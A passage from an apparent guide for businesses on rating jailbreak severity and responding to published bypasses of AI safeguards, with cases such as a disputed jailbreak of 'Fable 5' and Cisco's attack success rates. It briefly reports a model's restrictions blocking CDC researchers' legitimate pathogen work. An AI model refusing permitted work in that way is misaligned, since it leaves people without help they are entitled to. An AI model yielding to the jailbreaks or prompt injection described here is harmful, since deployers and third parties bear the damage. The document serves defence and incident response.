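Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, which covers a wider range of problems, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. Resilient Cyber's author has a stake in that project as a founding member. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS, NIST and the National Security Agency, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce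 the providers' influence but not remove it.

### A baseline that keeps moving

Capability gain depends on what else is available, and that changes with every new model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that common industry practices might help resolve. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that today's advanced cyber capability may later become routine defensive practice.

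The argument for a moving baseline is that attackers' options change. For example, it would make no sense in 2026 to rate a jailbreak as critical just because it gets a model to find Log4Shell, a vulnerability that has been public since 2021.

However, under this scoring, weak guardrails at one company would make jailbreaks of everyone else's models look less serious. Suppose a jailbreak of one provider's model scores CJS-3, and then a less careful company releases a model that does the same task for anyone who asks. The jailbreak's score drops to CJS-0, and the first provider has less reason to fix it, even though attackers now have more help than before.

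The severity of a jailbreak also depends on the attacker, since output that helps a novice can be useless to an expert. The Forum's 2026 report recommends that threat models cover everyone from novices to the most advanced hacking groups. Anthropic's top score requires expert-level output or significant help to experts. That suits a scale focused on national security, but it could understate the severity of a jailbreak that helps 10,000 beginners become competent thieves.

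The scores can still be useful, but each one should come with a date, the tools the scorer used for comparison, and the kind of attacker the scorer had in mind.

### Harms outside cybersecurity

The CJS scale covers only cyber misuse. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers leave out most fraud and scams, so a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write letters to defraud pensioners may have no CJS level. Jailbreaks that produce help with biological weapons, defamation or unauthorised discounts may not have one either.

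Some of these harms would fit the same four axes. For biological weapons, a scorer could measure capability gain against textbooks and published research. But anyone can write an insult without a model, so capability gain doesn't measure the harm to a company, which comes from having its name on the insult.

A rival score already covers any subject. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10:

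score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works on + 0.30 × quality of the output)

0DIN's example jailbreak scores 6.95. It affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces output with an average quality of 80%. The formula has no term for capability gain, so the score would be the same whether the output was new or available in any library. This avoids the problem of a moving baseline but ignores what an attacker gains. A company could use 0DIN's score to judge whether switching providers would help, since a jailbreak that works on every vendor's models would still work after the switch.

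### Public danger is not company risk

All of these scores describe a jailbreak in general, not what it could do to a particular company. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique has very different consequences in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to live systems.

FIRST, which maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), groups the measures in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* by whether they cover a vulnerability's fixed characteristics (Base), what changes over time (Threat) or what is unique to a user's environment (Environmental). In CVSS, capability gain and discoverability would belong under Threat, because both can change in a day. The CJS scale has no Environmental measures, so the deployer has to supply them. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't, because most never supplied them for CVSS.

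The retailer in the earlier example expected to lose £6,000 a year to misuse of its chatbot, or £90,000 if the bot could create working discount codes. A new jailbreak that raised the attackers' success rate from 5% to 50% would have the same CJS level in both cases, but the expected loss would rise tenfold, to £60,000 a year without the codes and £900,000 with them. If the provider blocked the jailbreak after a week, the expected loss for that week would be about £1,200 without the codes and £17,300 with them.

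A company can get most of the way to its own estimate with three questions.

**Can our users carry out the jailbreak?** It may work only on another version of the model, or need a longer conversation than the product allows. If the technique also works from inside a document, "users" should include outsiders whose documents an agent reads. The quickest way to answer this question is to ask the provider.

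Whether a jailbreak can affect the company's data or actions depends on the model's permissions, which the company already controls. If the model can only write text, the company should still ask what promises or disclosures that text could contain in the company's name.

**Would we notice?** A company can't tell whether anybody has used the jailbreak against it unless it keeps logs and somebody reads them. The provider's monitoring is unlikely to flag a false promise about a sofa.

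Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that gets CJS-4, and it affects the model that four companies use:

| Deployment | Can users reach it? | Does it touch data or actions? | Would the company notice? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo-writing assistant | Staff only | No | Probably, from account logs | Low |
| Furniture shop's returns chatbot | Anyone | No, it only writes text | Only if someone reads the conversations | Low to moderate |
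| Purchasing assistant that can email anyone | Staff, and perhaps suppliers through their quotes | Yes, confidential prices | Perhaps, from mail logs | High |
| Coding agent sold to the public | Anyone who pays | Yes, it runs code | Only with good monitoring | Urgent |

The shop still has some reason to prioritize the jailbreak, because a stranger could use its chatbot for free help with an attack and get the shop into trouble with its provider. But a trick that gets an 80% discount from the same chatbot would cost the shop more, and that trick has no CJS level.

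When a company can't yet answer a question, it can assume the worst, as FIRST does in CVSS for Threat and Environmental measures that nobody has filled in. A deployer would then assume that users can reach the jailbreak, that it touches company data and that nobody would notice. This creates a strong incentive to find the actual answers, which should take about ten minutes for the memo assistant.

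## Responding when a bypass is made public

Most companies will first hear of a new bypass from a headline or a social media post, and within minutes somebody senior will ask whether the company is affected. A company that has already decided who answers that question and what would make it act can usually settle the matter within an hour.

### What the official guidance covers

The main official guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). It lists ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several suit any company that runs AI agents. The company should build a way to stop an agent quickly, write down how it will respond to defined scenarios, run drills, give outsiders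 somewhere to report problems, and check that containment works before restarting the agent.

But the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". They define an incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. A footnote therefore excludes prompt injection, and the same reasoning would exclude most jailbreaks, because the user gives the instructions. These are the two attacks a deployer is most likely to read about. The agencies also leave severity scores for incidents to future work. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

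NIST knows about some of these gaps. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November bulletin about a meeting in May, lists as future work clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and updating NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents. In slides for the May meeting, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still presenting proposals for how to define an AI incident.

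Other guidance addresses deployers directly, but only in general terms. In May, CISA (2026) and partner agencies, including Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), released advice on adopting AI agents. They tell organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to keep monitoring what their agents do. In an earlier playbook, CISA explains how companies that adopt AI can voluntarily share information about incidents. A company still has to work out for itself what to do when a jailbreak becomes public.

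### Triggers to set in advance

Some facts justify urgent action if the technique could plausibly work on the company's own deployment. They call for different responses.

| Trigger | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach an agent that can send, pay, delete or change things | Make the agent read-only, or require approval for every action, before anyone has confirmed the claim | One hour |
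| Attackers are using the technique in real attacks | Search the logs, suspend suspicious accounts and have staff watch live conversations | Same day |
| No mitigation is in sight | Replace temporary measures with lasting ones, such as narrower permissions or a tested fallback model | One week |

The first response should need no discussion, because the company can undo it in minutes if the claim turns out to be false.

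Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Such groups want help with weapons or hacking, so news that they are using jailbreaks is most urgent for a company that sells a general assistant to the public.

A company can usually wait until the next working day to respond to a reported bypass if it doesn't use the affected version, if the model only writes text for staff, or if the output is freely available elsewhere. A provider's denial and a low severity rating are less reassuring than they seem, because both usually concern catastrophic misuse rather than what a company's chatbot might promise a customer.

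Companies can also set triggers for their own test results. Conley and Chang suggest holding a new release for review if the attack success rate in any of the weakest areas rises by more than three percentage points. Cisco can do this because it has thousands of test messages. A bank with 100 test conversations can't reliably detect such a small rise, so it would do better with a trigger based on a simple count, such as a third false promise.

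### The first hour

One named person should lead the response, with authority to restrict an agent without calling a meeting. They should first find the original claim and record which model and version it concerns, which product the tester used, and what the model produced. Without these details, a claim such as "Somebody jailbroke Claude" is too vague to check.

Next, they look for that version in the company's list of the models it uses, including models inside products bought from suppliers. If it isn't there, they record that and stop. If it is, they check who could use the jailbreak, what the jailbroken model could access and whether anyone would notice, assuming the worst until they know.

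Companies should immediately restrict any exposed agent that can change data or systems. Binance lost time during October's theft because it had no procedure ready for imposing restrictions.

Before the hour is up, the company should also send its provider some short questions:

- Does this affect our version, on the platform where we use it?
- Which guardrail failed?
- Has anyone used the technique against your customers?
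- What have you blocked, and when do you expect to block the rest?

A small company may get no personal reply, so it should set a deadline, perhaps the end of the day, after which it will act as though the answer to the first question is yes. Until somebody has checked, staff who deal with customers can say that the company is checking, but they shouldn't say that it is unaffected.

### The first day

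If the technique is public, the company can test it, but never in the live product. The tester needs the provider's permission, a separate account and dummy data. That account should have no access to anything valuable, because someone could hide malicious instructions in a "jailbreak", expecting hurried testers to copy it.

The company should test whether the technique causes any of the failures on its own list. A bank, for example, can check whether the technique makes its chatbot promise a refund, without asking for anything dangerous. The provider should test whether the classifiers still block weapons requests.

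If thirty attempts at the bypass all fail, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10%. That risk is acceptable for a memo assistant, but a company should keep the extra approvals on an agent that pays suppliers until the provider has a fix.

If the method is secret, the company can't test it. The company can rerun its regression suite in case the provider has already changed something, but it will have to rely mostly on permissions.

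Meanwhile, a colleague should copy the relevant logs before they are automatically deleted and search them for signs of the attack, going back to the first known use of the technique, which may be weeks before the article. The person in charge should decide by the evening whether to leave the deployment alone, restrict it or switch models.

### The first week

When the provider announces a fix, the company should retest the attack, along with harmless requests that resemble it. An emergency fix can block too much, as Fable 5's customers found in July. If both tests go well, the company can lift its temporary restrictions one at a time. Each restriction needs an owner and an end date, or it is likely to remain in place after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

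A one-page record is enough. It should give the claim and its source, when the company heard about it, the affected version, the provider's answers, the test results, the decision and who made it. The record matters most when the company decides to do nothing, because a regulator, an insurer or a customer may later ask why.

### The disputed claim about Fable 5

Shortly after Fable 5's release on 9 June, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny published several screenshots and Fable 5's alleged system prompt.

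Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and doesn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious harms. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

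The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic uses the word only for something that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with, for example, a bioweapon. In the ordinary sense, getting a model to continue after it has refused is already a bypass, because refusal training is a guardrail too. Pliny's screenshots may well show that refusal training failed, but they don't establish that the classifiers failed. The main evidence that the classifiers worked is Anthropic's review of its own system.

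It is also unclear which model wrote the outputs that Anthropic disowned. They may have come from Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. If so, even the person making the claim could have been wrong about which model produced them.

Some accounts soon left out the uncertainty. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the widely read security blog Schneier on Security, stated flatly that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Amazon's researchers had reported a different bypass the same week, so a company also had to work out which one an account described.

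Most companies would have had little to do in the first hour, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days and they weren't using it. A bank already running its chatbot on Fable 5 had no reason to switch the chatbot off, but it should have rerun its tests for false promises and abuse, which depend more on refusal training than on Anthropic's classifiers.

A hospital could have made no changes to a tool that only summarised notes for doctors. If patients could talk to the assistant, though, the hospital should have taken the part of the disclosure about psychological manipulation seriously. Anthropic's reply was mostly about weapons and cyberattacks, so it offered little reassurance to anyone responsible for a distressed patient. Staff should have read a sample of patients' conversations every day until the hospital had done its own test.

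A software firm whose customers used Fable 5 to run code had the most urgent need to respond. It should have required approval for the agent's actions while it asked Anthropic whether the bypass had defeated the classifiers, then relaxed the rule once it had an answer and a clean retest. By Friday night the same firm would have needed its fallback model, because a government order unrelated to Pliny's screenshots had taken Fable 5 offline.

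### The 88% headline

On 27 July, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* put an 88% success rate in its headline. The article combined two pieces of work. In the first, which the Wall Street Journal had reported, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The article gave no success rate for that demonstration. The second was a test of 15 models with success rates from 8% to 88%, which matches the one Conley and Chang had published in May.

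The 88% in the May test was the score for one model, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. It covered many kinds of harmful request, including murder and bomb threats, so it doesn't show that 88% of questions about biological weapons got through. The five Claude models scored between 11% and 16% in the same conversations. Most models faced only about five attacks in each category, so one more successful attack would have raised a model's biology score by about 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang also warn against reading the results as a rate of real-world harm.

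The demonstration shows that a persistent expert could get some information about biological weapons out of three leading products, but not how often this works or how much the information would help.

The article's account of ordinary users is more worrying than the 88% figure. Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer, and experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which covers the same investigation, adds that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow some of the answers. It is still unclear whether chatbots create new danger or only make existing information easier to find.

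In Cisco's report, 23% of single messages seeking "specialized advice" succeeded across all 15 models, one of the highest rates for any kind of content. This was more relevant to a bank than biology, which it didn't need to do anything about that week. A bank that isn't allowed to give unreviewed investment advice should have checked that its own tests covered requests for it, in long conversations as well as single messages.

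For a hospital, the most useful detail was that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. A hospital that reacted to the headline by adding a stricter biology filter might have blocked its own doctors too. It should have asked its infection specialists to try some routine questions and, if the assistant refused to answer, applied for vetted access or found another model.

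A software firm should have looked up its own model and settings. If it was running Grok 4.1 Fast in a public product with reasoning off, it had good reason to turn reasoning on that day and then test the product. Most other firms could have waited for the weekly review, since the figures were already two months old.

### Why customers often learn late

The big providers' standard contracts don't require them to tell customers about jailbreaks, and sometimes the provider doesn't know about a jailbreak either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find one often have nowhere safe to report it. The two have had to rely on personal contacts to reach the right team, which most researchers can't do. When they tried the reporting tools in Google's products, they found a thumbs-down button that produced no acknowledgement and a legal form that came with no promise of action. Neither let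 them describe how the jailbreak worked. Many jailbreakers post on X instead, where the provider, its customers and criminals can all find out at the same time.

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. The Fable 5 case mostly supports them, as Anthropic blocked nearly all uses of Amazon's reported technique within about two weeks. Google is right that no single fix ends the problem, but customers still benefit from each fix.

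Confidentiality agreements create a different delay, between when the provider learns of a jailbreak and when its customers do. The agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons-related jailbreak bounties let the company block publication indefinitely. They also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another provider whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a working method before the fix would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

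Deployers could run most of the response procedure without knowing the bypass method if they received a notice giving the affected versions, the kind of output the bypass produces and the expected date of a fix.

Customers may not get even that if the provider considers the jailbreak minor, and providers grade severity themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that providers have a reason to grade low, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. They also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging reports, since a written record of a known flaw could help a plaintiff prove negligence. As evidence that AI companies worry about liability, they point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony is suggestive, but it doesn't show that any company ignored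 a jailbreak report for fear of lawsuits.

A provider that wants to warn everyone affected by a bypass may be unable to reach them all. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), Longpre and Appel observed that companies often build models into products without the public knowing, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs a warning. For example, a shop that bought its chatbot from a small supplier may not know whose model it uses.

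Reporting has improved somewhat since June. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone without requiring a confidentiality agreement, and lets them report the same jailbreak to other affected providers. But it pays nothing, and anyone who finds a biological jailbreak still has to report it through the closed bounty.

In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The center has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. It contacts the affected vendors, agrees with them on a limited period of secrecy and publishes an advisory once they have fixes. FLARE-AI gives a deployer another way to report a jailbreak that affects more than its own product if its provider doesn't answer. The tool is at an early stage and depends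 on AI companies choosing to cooperate, so a deployer should still write to its provider first.

Longpre and Appel's proposed report form is a good template for either route. It covers the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. They also recommend stating how often the bad output appears (for example, three times in 50 attempts), which gives a provider far more information than one screenshot.

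### The cost of reacting too much or too little

The bank in the earlier example loses about £3,300 for each day without its chatbot. Suppose that, after reading a headline about a bypass, it estimates a 10% chance that the technique works on its chatbot and expects to lose £2,000 a day if it does (both figures are invented). Leaving the chatbot on would then cost an expected £200 a day, and switching it off would cost more than 16 times as much.

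The manufacturer's purchasing assistant is different, because one successful attack costs £400,000. If blocking its outgoing email costs £150 a day in buyers' time, the block is worthwhile if the chance of a successful attack that day exceeds about one in 2,700. The manufacturer should therefore block the email first and investigate afterwards.

Hurriedly switching to another model can be the most damaging response. A company that left Claude Opus 4.5 for Gemini 3 Pro after the July headline would have moved from an 11% attack success rate to 73% in Cisco's conversation test. A larger model isn't necessarily safer either, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored 12% and the full GPT-5.4 about 25%. The company also wouldn't have tested the new model with its own prompts and tools. Unless it has already tested a fallback, it is usually better off restricting its current model.

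People tend to become complacent after a few false alarms. The best protection is to keep the first check cheap enough that nobody is tempted to skip it. Twenty checks a year, each taking an hour at £30 an hour, cost £600.

### Who has to be told

A published jailbreak does not by itself create a general legal duty for a deployer to notify anyone. Notification duties mostly depend on what has happened to people or their data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not tell the authorities about the users who asked ChatGPT for poisons and biological weapons, and it had no legal obligation to do so.

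| What happened | Whom to tell | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Someone published a bypass, and the company finds no sign of its use | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Not applicable |
| A British bank's chatbot exposed customers' personal data | The data protection regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely; the customers too if the risk is high | Within 72 hours for the regulator; without undue delay for customers |
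| An American hospital exposed unsecured patient records | The patients and the federal health department | Within 60 days for patients; the department can get reports of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people yearly |
| A software firm's agent damaged a customer's system | The customer | By the deadline in the contract |

A British bank must also tell its financial regulators anything they would reasonably expect to be told, which could include a serious chatbot failure that exposed no data. From December 2027, deployers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents. If a chatbot has given customers false information, the company should correct it promptly even if no rule requires it to notify them, because a customer who relies on the false information may have a legal claim.

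The UK's 72-hour deadline for reporting a personal data breach starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, even if the investigation has barely begun. Whoever takes charge in the first hour should therefore write down the time, and call a lawyer as soon as there are signs in the logs that personal data leaked.
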